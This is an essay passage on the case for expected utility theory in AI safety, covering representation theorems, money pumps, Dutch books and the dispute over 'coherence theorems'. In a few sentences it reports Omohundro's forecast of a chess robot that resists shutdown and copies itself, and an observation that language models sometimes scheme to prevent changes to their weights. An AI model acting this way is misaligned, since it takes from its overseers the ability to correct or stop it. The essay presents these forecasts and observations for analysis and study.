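# The combined case for expected utility in AI safety: coherence theorems, coherence theories and their disputed premises

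## Expected utility and the claim that many arguments support it

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that follows the theory assigns each possible outcome a number called its utility. For each option, it weights the utilities by the probabilities of the outcomes and adds them up, then picks the option with the highest total. Economists have used the theory since the 1940s to model how people buy, invest and bargain. Many writers on AI safety use it to model future AI systems, and they often start from that model when they predict that such systems would seek resources or resist shutdown.

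Support for expected utility comes from theorems that derive it from axioms about preference, arguments that an agent with other preferences can lose money for nothing, a result in statistics called the complete class theorem, and the track record of theories that start from it. Defenders tend to present these as all supporting the same conclusion, and they trust the combined case more than any one part of it.

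### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The theory begins with an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. "An orange if this coin lands heads, a plum if it lands tails" is a lottery, and so is "an apple for certain". A ≽ B means that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. The notation pA + (1−p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

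In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A stranger offers to take one apple and flip a fair coin, giving one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the bet is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple, so the bet is worth taking. The probabilities don't affect this choice, since either prize beats the apple. They do matter if the tails prize is a single plum. Tails then leaves the person worse off, but the expected utility, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, is still above 1.

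The philosopher Adam Bales gives the general formula in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023):

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s_a)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world s. Cr(s) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that s is the actual state, and U(s_a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state. Utility can differ from monetary value. A coin bet that wins £10 or loses £4 has an expected monetary value of £3, but a person who needs her last £4 for the bus home may still have good reason to refuse it. The scale of utility is arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding a million to each changes no choice.

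In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer to the suspicion that utility numbers are the theorist's invention. They proved that an agent whose preferences over lotteries obey a few axioms (four in the version Bales uses) will behave as if it had a utility function and maximized its expectation.

- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals.
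- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. A good enough chance of A makes the risk of C worth running, and a poor enough chance does not.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C. Someone who prefers an orange to a plum also prefers a 30% chance of an orange to a 30% chance of a plum, provided the other 70% brings the same thing either way.

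A proof of this kind is called a representation theorem. Conversely, an agent that violates any of the four axioms has no such representation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, extended the approach to agents that have only their own degrees of belief to rely on.

### The standard coherence argument

None of this explains why an agent with other preferences should care. The usual answer relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, one for which some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. Doing nothing would have left her with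 the same orange and three more apples, so we can see that something went wrong without knowing how much she likes oranges. She lost the three apples because her trades fit no single rate of exchange between the two fruits.

A coherence argument generalizes from Alice to advanced AI. Spelled out along the lines that Bales proposes, it goes like this:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
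2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not accept such trades.
3. So the preferences of these systems will satisfy all four axioms.
4. Any agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms behaves as if it maximizes expected utility.
5. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

Only line 4 is a theorem. Bales calls line 1 "exploitability" and line 2 "avoidance". The case for avoidance is informal. It holds that developers will work hard to make these systems capable, the market will drop those that perform badly, and AI tools will speed up both processes. Giving things away for nothing is a form of incompetence, so these pressures should remove it. Bales adds a further premise, "informativeness", which says that knowing a system behaves as an expected utility maximizer must help to predict what it will do. Otherwise the conclusion is useless.

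Bales rejects all three premises as they stand, though he thinks weaker versions may survive. His objection to the exploitability premise concerns the continuity axiom. He points out that the closest thing to a money pump against an agent that violates this axiom is a case where the agent would pay a fixed penny to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of some bad outcome. That choice may be odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

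Much of the AI safety literature uses a shorter version of the argument, which replaces the steps about axioms with the claim that there are "coherence theorems" by which any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In a 2023 post called "There are no coherence theorems", the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no theorem has this content. Several of the cited results, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do, since they show that an agent will accept a set of bets that guarantees a net loss, but they constrain only the agent's degrees of belief and not its preferences. The complete class theorem also involves dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness. The longer version does not need one theorem that establishes the whole claim, but it does need an argument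 for each axiom.

### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The argument entered AI safety in 2007 through Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was trying to build software that could rewrite itself. In a talk at the Singularity Summit that September, Omohundro (2007) said he found the economists' axioms unsatisfying because they listed conditions one had to accept to count as rational, and nobody could be sure that an AI system with a complicated history would obey any particular list. He thought it would be much stronger to show that disobeying the axioms leaves a system worse off.

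Omohundro therefore recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is anything that uses up an agent's resources (space, time, matter or free energy) with no benefit by the agent's own standards. His simplest example is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so keeps driving around the bay until the fuel runs out. There are also vulnerabilities in choices with known odds, such as roulette, and in choices with unknown odds, such as horse races. In these, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the agent will accept and that profit the bookmaker whatever happens. Omohundro concluded that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. A month later, in a lecture at Stanford, he attributed this result to von Neumann, Anscombe and Aumann (Omohundro 2007), although they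 had proved a theorem about axioms, not vulnerabilities.

Evolution corrects only the mistakes that actually come up, whereas a self-improving AI system can look ahead for situations in which it would lose out and repair itself in advance. Omohundro told the Summit audience about a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours, every day for a month, because evolution had never had to deal with bumpers. According to the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the paper behind the talks, self-improvement causes systems to converge on the economists' model. From this Omohundro derived four "drives", toward efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off and copies itself onto other machines, though nobody programmed it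 to do either.

The proof was in an appendix to the 2007 paper. The mathematician Warren Smith summarized it in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (2008). An adversary can lead an agent with cyclic preferences around the cycle and charge a fee at every step, so an unexploitable agent has no cyclic preferences. If an agent values a lottery between A and B above the probability-weighted average of their utilities, a bookmaker can sell it the lottery, run it, and buy back the outcome for less on average. Repeating this often enough drains the agent's resources, so an unexploitable agent must value lotteries at their expected utility.

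Smith admired how few axioms the proof needs, but conceded that it does seem to need something like money and agents willing to pay it to reach better states. This concedes more than it appears to, because an agent with a price for every change of state can already compare any two states, so assuming money in this way also assumes completeness. The bookmaker also profits from lotteries only on average. Over many rounds the profit becomes nearly certain, but that is still weaker than the guaranteed loss in line 1.

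Yudkowsky's 2017 essay for the explanatory website Arbital credits Omohundro with the city example and turns the idea into a general pattern. Its main example is a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as he can with $100 million. A $1 million liver transplant would save one child, and a $100,000 dialysis machine would save three people. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more people for less money. If no such change to his budget would save more lives, his choices look as though he put one consistent dollar value on a life, setting aside projects too large for the money he has left. The purely qualitative requirement that he waste no lives therefore implies a dollar value, even if he has none in mind.

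Yudkowsky claimed less for these demonstrations than later readers sometimes did. In a footnote, he describes them as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. For choice under uncertainty, he points to the complete class theorem, which he admits he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration. His conclusion about AI is also more guarded than Omohundro's. He holds that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but that if humans cannot see a powerful system defeating its own purposes, it will look coherent to them even if it makes subtler mistakes.

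### Two versions of the family claim

Yudkowsky ends the essay by picturing the theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". Each shows, roughly, that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behavior has a corresponding kind of consistency. He writes that expected utility is the only structure with a large family of such theorems behind it, and that its academic competitors have nothing comparable. He therefore offers probabilities, utility functions and expected utility as the obvious interim answer, both for people checking their own reasoning and for people guessing what an advanced AI would look like from outside.

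The claim that many theorems converge on expected utility needs different evidence from the claim that no rival theory has comparable support. The second is a historical observation, which a good enough rival could overturn. The convergence counts for most if the theorems reach the same conclusion from separate starting points. However, Yudkowsky's two examples of professional-grade theorems do not support quite the same conclusion. Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief and has no bearing on what an agent should prefer, while the complete class theorem is about rules for acting on observations.

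Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, defends expected utility in another way. In a review of Thornley's post, she treats the dispute over theorems as somewhat secondary. She thinks Thornley attacked a "weak man", the inference that agents who avoid dominated strategies maximize expected utility and therefore have goals.

Kosoy begins with goals instead. AI safety is already about goal-directed systems: people want AI to achieve goals for them, they worry about systems with bad goals, and stopping such a system is also a goal. Researchers therefore don't need a theorem to derive goal-directedness, but they do need a useful mathematical formalism for studying it. The theorems' assumptions fit common intuitions about rational, goal-directed behavior but can still be disputed, so Kosoy considers the theorems moderate evidence that expected utility belongs in the formalism.

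Kosoy gives more weight to control theory, learning theory and game theory, which she calls "coherence theories", than to the theorems. She argues that no single theorem settles a philosophical question and that the evidence has to be taken as a whole. These theories all developed around expected utility, and she thinks people who study them become increasingly convinced that it captures something central about pursuing a goal. On this view, disputing an axiom is a poor way to attack expected utility. A serious critic would show where the existing theories fail because they rely on it and how an alternative does better. Kosoy thinks infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped to develop, improves on ordinary Bayesian decision theory in this way.

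Kosoy's version is the more robust of the two because most of its evidence would remain if a theorem failed. It achieves this by assuming that advanced AI systems will have goals, which coherence arguments were often meant to show. The view she calls a weak man has also had defenders. Omohundro, for example, argued from the harm vulnerabilities cause to the form self-improving systems will take, and from that to what they will pursue.

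### Formalism, norm and prediction

Kosoy argues that expected utility is a useful formalism for studying goal-directed systems, whereas Omohundro predicts that advanced AI will behave as if it maximized expected utility. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a rational agent ought to maximize it. People often conflate these claims, although each could be true without the others.

The usefulness of expected utility theory does not establish that people should act as expected utility maximizers. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) observe that the formalism, a probability function and a utility function that together rank options, has many applications besides a theory of rational decision. They argue that representation theorems cannot justify the rule that people should maximize expected utility. If they are right, an engineer can still use a utility function to model a thermostat or a trading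 program.

Showing that agents should maximize expected utility also does not show that they will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about many real choices, and that this leaves open whether people should follow it. Omohundro thought it ironic that economists had named their rational agent *Homo economicus*, since it described humans badly and would, he expected, describe machines much better. He expected self-improvement to make the difference, but that is a claim about how AI systems develop, which no theorem about preferences contains. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of his forecast, objects that even if every other kind of agent is exploitable, it does not follow directly that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer.

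Bales considers only the prediction. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose, so "A ≻ B" describes what a system would do if offered both. He takes no position on whether the system calculates utilities internally. He also warns that results may not carry over from one debate to the other. A money pump may rest on an assumption that is true of ideally rational agents but not of the AI systems people actually build.

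Some of those systems now exist. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern) begins with the observation that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their own weights, much as Omohundro's chess robot would. The essay gives two possible explanations: almost any mind might converge on such behavior once it is smart enough, or the models might be imitating what people have predicted and feared about AI. Only the first explanation would confirm Omohundro's forecast.

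## Representation theorems and what their axioms prove

In the standard coherence argument, only the step from the four axioms to expected utility is a theorem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On expected utility* (2022), complains that people who cite such theorems usually list the axioms without explaining the proof. A short outline of the proof shows where the utility numbers come from and what each axiom contributes.

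### Building the utility scale

If there are finitely many outcomes, an agent with complete and transitive preferences can rank them from best to worst, possibly with ties. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome A is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1−p of the worst.

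Yudkowsky gives the example of a fruit lover who prefers oranges to apples and apples to plums. On a scale where an orange has a utility of 1 and a plum has a utility of 0, the utility of an apple depends on how the fruit lover chooses between an apple and a gamble that pays an orange or, failing that, a plum. The fruit lover takes the gamble if the chance of an orange is 90% and keeps the apple if it is 5%. If the two options are equally good when the chance is 1/3, an apple has a utility of 1/3.

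Continuity guarantees that this crossing point exists. Carlsmith asks whether any risk of death is small enough to accept for a good restaurant meal instead of a mediocre one. He thinks so, because probabilities can be arbitrarily small. For someone who disagreed, the construction would fail. Suppose the good meal has utility 1 and death has utility 0, and a gamble gives the good meal with probability p and death otherwise. This person would prefer the mediocre meal to the gamble at every p below 1, but prefer the gamble at p = 1, so no number could serve as the mediocre meal's utility.

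The construction needs completeness to assign utilities as well as to produce the initial ranking. An agent might keep the apple when the chance of an orange is below 20%, gamble when it is above 50%, and in between neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. Its attitude to apples then corresponds to a range of probabilities, and its preferences don't single out one of them as the utility.

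Independence ensures that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better. For example, an agent that prefers oranges to plums might choose between a 90% chance of an orange and a 50% chance, with a plum otherwise. Following Carlsmith's method, we can line up the two gambles so that both give an orange in the same 50% of cases and a plum in the same 10%. In the remaining 40%, the first gives an orange and the second gives a plum. Under independence, only the cases where the gambles differ affect the agent's preference, so it must prefer the 90% chance.

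With some help from continuity, independence also lets us replace any prize in a lottery with something equally good. Let L be a 90% chance of an apple and a 10% chance of a plum, and let M be a 25% chance of an orange and a 75% chance of a plum. Replacing the apple in L with the gamble that matches it gives a 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 chance of an orange, and a plum otherwise. M gives only a 0.25 chance of an orange, so the fruit lover must prefer L. The figure 0.3 is also the expected utility of L. In general, if A is as good as a chance q of the best outcome and B is as good as a chance r, then a lottery with probability p of A and 1−p of B is as good as a chance pq + (1−p)r. In terms of utility:

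u(pA + (1−p)B) = p · u(A) + (1−p) · u(B)

The expected utility formula comes from the way chances combine when one gamble is the prize in another, so the proof doesn't need to assume that the agent multiplies or adds anything. It does assume that the agent cares only about the overall chances and not about the number of stages in the gamble. Someone who hates suspense might care about the stages too. Carlsmith's remedy is to include any fear, nervousness or regret in the description of the prizes. This protects the axioms, but an observer then has to know what the agent counts as an outcome before accusing it of violating an axiom.

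The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. Yudkowsky used 2 for an orange, 1 for an apple and 0.5 for a plum, which we get by multiplying the utilities above by 1.5 and adding 0.5. On his scale L has an expected utility of 0.95 and M has 0.875, so L still ranks higher. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant would preserve the ranking, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the order of temperatures.

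Other changes do not preserve the agent's choices. Squaring the original utilities gives 1, 1/9 and 0, which still ranks the three fruits correctly but gives L a utility of only 0.1, compared with 0.25 for M. The scale is therefore unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Ratios of utility differences are meaningful because they do not depend on that choice. On both correct scales, the step from apple to orange is twice the step from plum to apple. Ratios of the utilities themselves do depend on it, since an orange has twice the utility of an apple on one scale and three times on the other.

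### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with their probabilities attached. That suits coins and dice but not the question of whether it will rain or a rail strike will go ahead. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage starts with states of the world, outcomes, and acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. The agent ranks acts. If someone would rather win an orange in the event of rain than in the event of a strike, with a plum as the consolation prize in both cases, Savage infers that this person considers rain more likely. His main axioms are as follows:

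- Ordering: preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the preference between them depends only on the other states. This is Savage's counterpart of independence.
- Stable tastes: whether the agent prefers one outcome to another does not depend on which state obtains.
- Stable bets: which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
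- Fine division: the agent can divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome on any single piece never overturns a strict preference.

Savage proved that, given two further technical conditions, such an agent acts as if it had exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

Inferring an agent's probabilities from its preferences depends heavily on the assumption of stable tastes. Someone may prefer "an umbrella if it rains" to "an umbrella if it stays dry" while thinking rain unlikely, because umbrellas are more useful in the rain. An observer who ignored this would wrongly infer that the person thinks rain is more likely than not. Savage's completeness axiom is also more demanding than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. His acts include every assignment of outcomes to states, so the agent must rank even acts that nothing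 could bring about, such as one that yields a dry walk home without an umbrella in a state where it pours.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. Their agent has preferences over propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella", and an act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. To prefer A to B is, roughly, to prefer the news that A is true. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For incompatible propositions A and B:

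des(A or B) = [P(A) · des(A) + P(B) · des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Here the ordering axiom requires the agent to have complete and transitive preferences over all propositions except contradictions. An averaging axiom requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when A and B are incompatible. Bolker and Jeffrey also need a way to tell whether two equally good propositions are equally probable. They use "or" to join each one to the same third proposition, which is better or worse than both, and check whether the results are still equally good. Their impartiality axiom requires the answer to be the same whichever third proposition they use. The remaining assumptions are a form of continuity and an endless supply of more specific propositions.

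The drawback of this approach is that preferences no longer determine the agent's probabilities unless desirabilities are unbounded in both directions. When they are bounded in either direction, two people could rank every proposition alike and still assign different probabilities to rain.

These three results differ in what the agent ranks and in where the probabilities come from, but each assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two of the items it ranks. Their agreement on expected utility is therefore not evidence for completeness. If capable agents can have incomplete preferences, none of the three results applies to those agents.

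### Cox on degrees of belief

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox published a theorem that doesn't involve preferences. He assumed that a reasoner assigns each proposition a real number, its plausibility, and that these numbers meet a few conditions. The plausibility of "not B" must depend only on the plausibility of B. The plausibility of "B and C" must depend only on how plausible B is and how plausible C is given B. For example, the plausibility that a candidate wins and then raises taxes should depend only on how plausible the win is and how plausible the tax rise is given a win.

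Let F be the function that combines the two plausibilities. A reasoner can work out the plausibility of "B and C and D" by grouping the propositions in either of two ways, and the answers must agree:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is well behaved and the equation holds over a whole interval of values, the reasoner can rescale the plausibilities so that F becomes multiplication, as in the product rule for probabilities. The other laws of probability then follow.

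An agent could satisfy all of Cox's conditions and still choose its actions at random. Cox also assumes a counterpart of completeness, because giving every proposition a single real number requires that the reasoner can compare any two propositions for plausibility.

In 1999 Joseph Halpern showed that the theorem fails in finite domains. A finite domain yields only finitely many combinations of x, y and z, so the equation constrains F at too few points. He constructed a domain of twelve elements whose plausibilities meet Cox's conditions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. The usual repair is to assume that the plausibilities are packed densely along the number line, an assumption no finite domain can satisfy. A defender can reply that a reasoner could always consider extra coin flips, which would fill the gaps. The conclusion then depends on how the reasoner would treat propositions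 it may never have reason to think about.

### What a representation theorem leaves open

None of the three representation theorems involves trades or an adversary, so they do not imply that an agent that violates an axiom loses anything it cares about.

The theorems do not justify their axioms either. Satisfying the axioms is equivalent to having an expected utility representation, so anyone convinced that a rational agent could depart from expected utility can conclude that rationality does not require all of the axioms. Defenders therefore need a separate argument for the axioms, and they often use money pumps.

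The axioms do not determine what an agent should want. Carlsmith considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving a thousand. Expected utility favors the gamble if saving a thousand lives is a thousand times as good as saving one, since the gamble saves ten lives on average. But the theorem does not establish that valuation. If a person who satisfies the axioms chooses the certain rescue, we learn only that their utility for saving a thousand lives is less than a hundred times their utility for saving one, with saving nobody set at zero.

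The theorems also yield only an "as if" description. If utility is scaled from 0 to 1, an agent that maximized the square of expected utility would make the same choices as one that maximized expected utility, and so would an agent that looked up each choice in a long enough table, so a representation theorem can't be used to distinguish them. As Carlsmith points out, philosophers who defend expected utility generally claim only that ideally rational agents act like maximizers, not that they calculate expected utility. For someone trying to predict an AI system, the theorem therefore constrains the pattern of its choices but gives no information about the mechanism that produces them.

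### The dispute over the name "coherence theorem"

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) uses "coherence theorem" only for a theorem that derives expected utility from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone, which none of the commonly cited results does. He says he took this definition from earlier writers, whom he quotes in an appendix. Omohundro wrote in 2008 that the expected utility theorem always gives a system a utility function unless the system has vulnerabilities. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in an essay critical of coherence arguments, wrote that anyone who deviates from expected utility theory must be executing a dominated strategy. So people did make the claim that Thornley attacks. But the appendix also quotes a reference page with a looser definition, which says that it must be possible to view an agent as consistent in some way "or else penalty Y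 happens". That page lists the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Cox's theorem as examples, although neither includes a penalty, unless breaking an axiom counts as one.

Adele Lopez, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected that Thornley's definition was too narrow. Lopez preferred Yudkowsky's looser formula about agents that avoid "shooting themselves in the foot", and was content to judge intuitively what that phrase means. By that standard, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would surely count as a coherence theorem. A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post drew a comparison with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no ranked voting system meets a short list of plausible conditions. Nobody denies that Arrow's theorem is about voting, even though it also rests on assumptions about what good voting looks like.

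Shah's objection was similar. He agreed with Thornley about what the theorems establish but did not think Thornley's use of words was reasonable. Shah held that, under that usage, the disputed claim is false mainly because it omits some of the conditions of the theorem behind it, namely completeness and perhaps transitivity.

Thornley replied that people may use the label as they like, but whatever they mean by it, either no such theorem exists or it cannot support the coherence argument. His position is stronger than his critics'. Omitting a condition is harmless when everyone accepts it, but completeness is the condition in dispute, and a reader of the short version would not know that the argument relies on it. The critics are right, though, that the title of his post suggests a broader claim than he establishes.

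Yudkowsky complained that Thornley had missed the difference between representation theorems and coherence theorems. As the terms are usually understood, a representation theorem shows that certain preferences can be described in a certain way, while a coherence theorem shows that being inconsistent exposes an agent to a loss. Yudkowsky offered to produce a coherence theorem by adding money pumps for transitivity and completeness to the complete class theorem. However, Thornley had already noted which results involve dominated strategies and which do not. Their actual disagreement is about whether the money pump for completeness works, which depends on how an agent would behave partway through a series of trades.

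The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that people who know only von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem misunderstand what the debate is about. He says it is not the main coherence theorem, and may not be one at all, because it assumes probabilities. The main theorems derive them, and he summarizes these theorems as showing that a system either acts like an expected utility maximizer under some probabilistic model or throws away resources. His examples are the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem, though Savage's derives probabilities without involving any resources that could be thrown away. Wentworth suspects that the "real" coherence theorem has not been discovered yet.

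## Money pumps and Dutch books

Money pumps and Dutch books are meant to show that an agent suffers a loss for breaking an axiom, which the representation theorems do not show. Money pumps use trades to test an agent's preferences, and Dutch books use bets to test its degrees of belief.

### Paying to go in a circle

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky retells Omohundro's story of the driver circling the bay as a story about taxis. The passenger prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Suppose each ride costs $50 and the passenger's preferences are strong enough that they will pay that much for each move. Starting in San Francisco, the passenger pays $50 to get to Berkeley, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to San Francisco. They are then back where they started and have spent $150.

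In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro adds that other agents have an incentive to look for such loops and take money from anyone who has one.

Rohin Shah turned this reasoning into a short theorem. Suppose an agent will always pay some fixed amount ε to swap an option for one it strictly prefers. If no series of trades can leave the agent with what it started with and less money, then its strict preferences contain no cycle. To prove this, suppose the agent strictly prefers A₂ to A₁, A₃ to A₂, and so on up to Aₙ, and also strictly prefers A₁ to Aₙ. If it starts with A₁ and is offered each of these n swaps in turn at price ε, it will accept them all and end up with A₁ and nε less money, which contradicts the assumption that no series of trades can do this.

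The argument depends heavily on the assumption about payment. Someone might prefer pineapple to mushrooms on a pizza and still not pay anything to get it. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book that tries to defend all the axioms of expected utility in this way, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson excludes such cases with a separate principle, that a strict preference always has some margin, so the agent would pay some price, however small, to satisfy it. In a finite cycle, the smallest of these prices can serve as Shah's fixed amount, as long as the agent's willingness to pay doesn't shrink as it gets poorer.

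### Why transitivity asks for more

An agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and likes sweeter coffee, but cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. The drinker is indifferent within each of these pairs, but can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Transitivity would require the drinker to find one lump at least as good as three. Shah's theorem does not apply here, because the drinker has only one strict preference and so no cycle of them. It also does not apply to an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C.

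Small prices can turn the coffee drinker's preferences into a cycle. Suppose the one-lump cup is free, the two-lump cup costs one cent and the three-lump cup costs two cents. The drinker prefers the one-lump cup to the two-lump cup, because they taste the same and the first is cheaper, and prefers the two-lump cup to the three-lump cup for the same reason. But the drinker also prefers the three-lump cup to the one-lump cup, as long as the better taste is worth two cents.

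This argument assumes that a cent is always enough to break a tie, which Gustafsson admits is a special case of transitivity. Someone with no preference between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston may still have no preference if the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that such a person's "indifference" behaves just like a preferential gap, and that the money pump for completeness therefore works against them.

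His other route to transitivity uses gambles instead of prices. Draw a ball that is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and let each of three tickets give a cup of coffee that depends on the color:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Ticket 2 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Ticket 3 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

Ticket 1 gives a better cup than ticket 2 if the ball is red and an equally good one otherwise. Ticket 2 is better than ticket 3 in the same way if the ball is blue, and ticket 3 is better than ticket 1 if it is green. An agent that prefers a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse therefore has cyclic preferences over the tickets. This argument works without adding a cent to an option to break each tie, but it still assumes completeness, because an agent with a preferential gap between two of the cups need not rank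 the tickets.

The essay *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* proves transitivity more directly by letting the bookmaker choose whenever the agent is indifferent. The bookmaker can then move the coffee drinker from three lumps to two and from two to one for free, then charge the drinker to go back to three. The essay's rationale is that an agent that avoids a loss only through a lucky random choice can still be exploited. The proof also requires the agent to choose something from every set of options, which the essay compares to assuming completeness.

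### When the agent sees the trades coming

The taxi passenger considers one ride at a time. A passenger who knows that there will be exactly three offers can instead reason backward from the last one, a method called backward induction. In San Jose, they would pay to return to San Francisco, so taking the second ride would lead them back to San Francisco. They prefer Berkeley to San Francisco, so they should decline the second ride and stay in Berkeley. The first ride is then a choice between Berkeley and San Francisco, and Berkeley is worth the fare. The pump fails because they finish $50 poorer but in a city they prefer.

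Gustafsson gets around it by asking for the money first. Adapted to the taxi story, his "upfront" pump makes up to three offers to someone in San Francisco:

1. Pay $1, and the driver will go away.
2. If you refuse, the driver will take you to San Jose for free.
3. If you refuse that as well, the driver will take you to Berkeley for free.

The passenger would accept the third offer, since they prefer Berkeley to San Francisco. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to Berkeley. They prefer San Jose to Berkeley, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to San Jose. They prefer San Francisco to San Jose by more than a dollar, so they pay. Foresight has led them to pay to stay in San Francisco, when they could have stayed for free by refusing every offer. If small changes in wealth never reverse the passenger's preferences, a longer version of the scheme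 can extract more than a million dollars.

Backward induction can be disputed because, in many decision problems, it requires agents to trust their future rationality even at points they could reach only by choosing irrationally. An agent that has just made a mistake may have little reason to expect to choose well next time. The upfront pump avoids this problem because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series of offers. The argument only needs to assume that an agent remains rational, and expects to remain so, until it makes a mistake. If an agent could reach the third offer without a mistake, it would accept that offer, which would make its earlier refusal of San Jose a mistake. So no agent reaches the third offer without a mistake, and the same reasoning applies to the second.

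A passenger might still avoid the money pump by deciding to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan when offered the free ride to Berkeley. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming decision-tree separability, which means that the choice at the third offer may depend only on what the passenger can still get.

Another way to escape the money pump is to redescribe the outcomes. A passenger who enjoys taxi rides has bought three pleasant trips and lost nothing. In a subtler example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But they prefer mountaineering to staying home when those are the only options, because staying home would then be cowardly. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" are different outcomes, these preferences don't form a cycle. But if every redescription is allowed, no series of choices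 could violate acyclicity.

Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Someone may reasonably care about being a coward, but Gustafsson thinks they cannot reasonably care about the mere fact that another option existed. This restriction is a claim about what it is reasonable to want. A philosopher can make such a claim when arguing about rationality, but someone predicting an AI system needs to know which differences the system actually cares about.

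### Two Dutch books

In Yudkowsky's first example, someone thinks that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. This person would give up one apple for a deal that pays 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because they value the deal at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands. Probabilities that sum to less than 1 lead to the opposite mistake. If the sum is 0.9, the person values a deal that pays 1.1 apples either way at only 0.99 apples, so they refuse to give up one apple for it.

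A bookmaker can do the same with tickets that pay $1. The person buys a ticket on heads for $0.60 and one on tails for $0.70. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person has spent $1.30 to get $1.

The second example concerns conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Suppose someone gives a candidate a 0.6 chance of winning an election, and a 0.7 chance of raising taxes given a win. The chance that the candidate wins and raises taxes should then be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but this person puts it at 0.2. They will buy or sell any of three tickets at these prices:

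- The win ticket costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the candidate wins.
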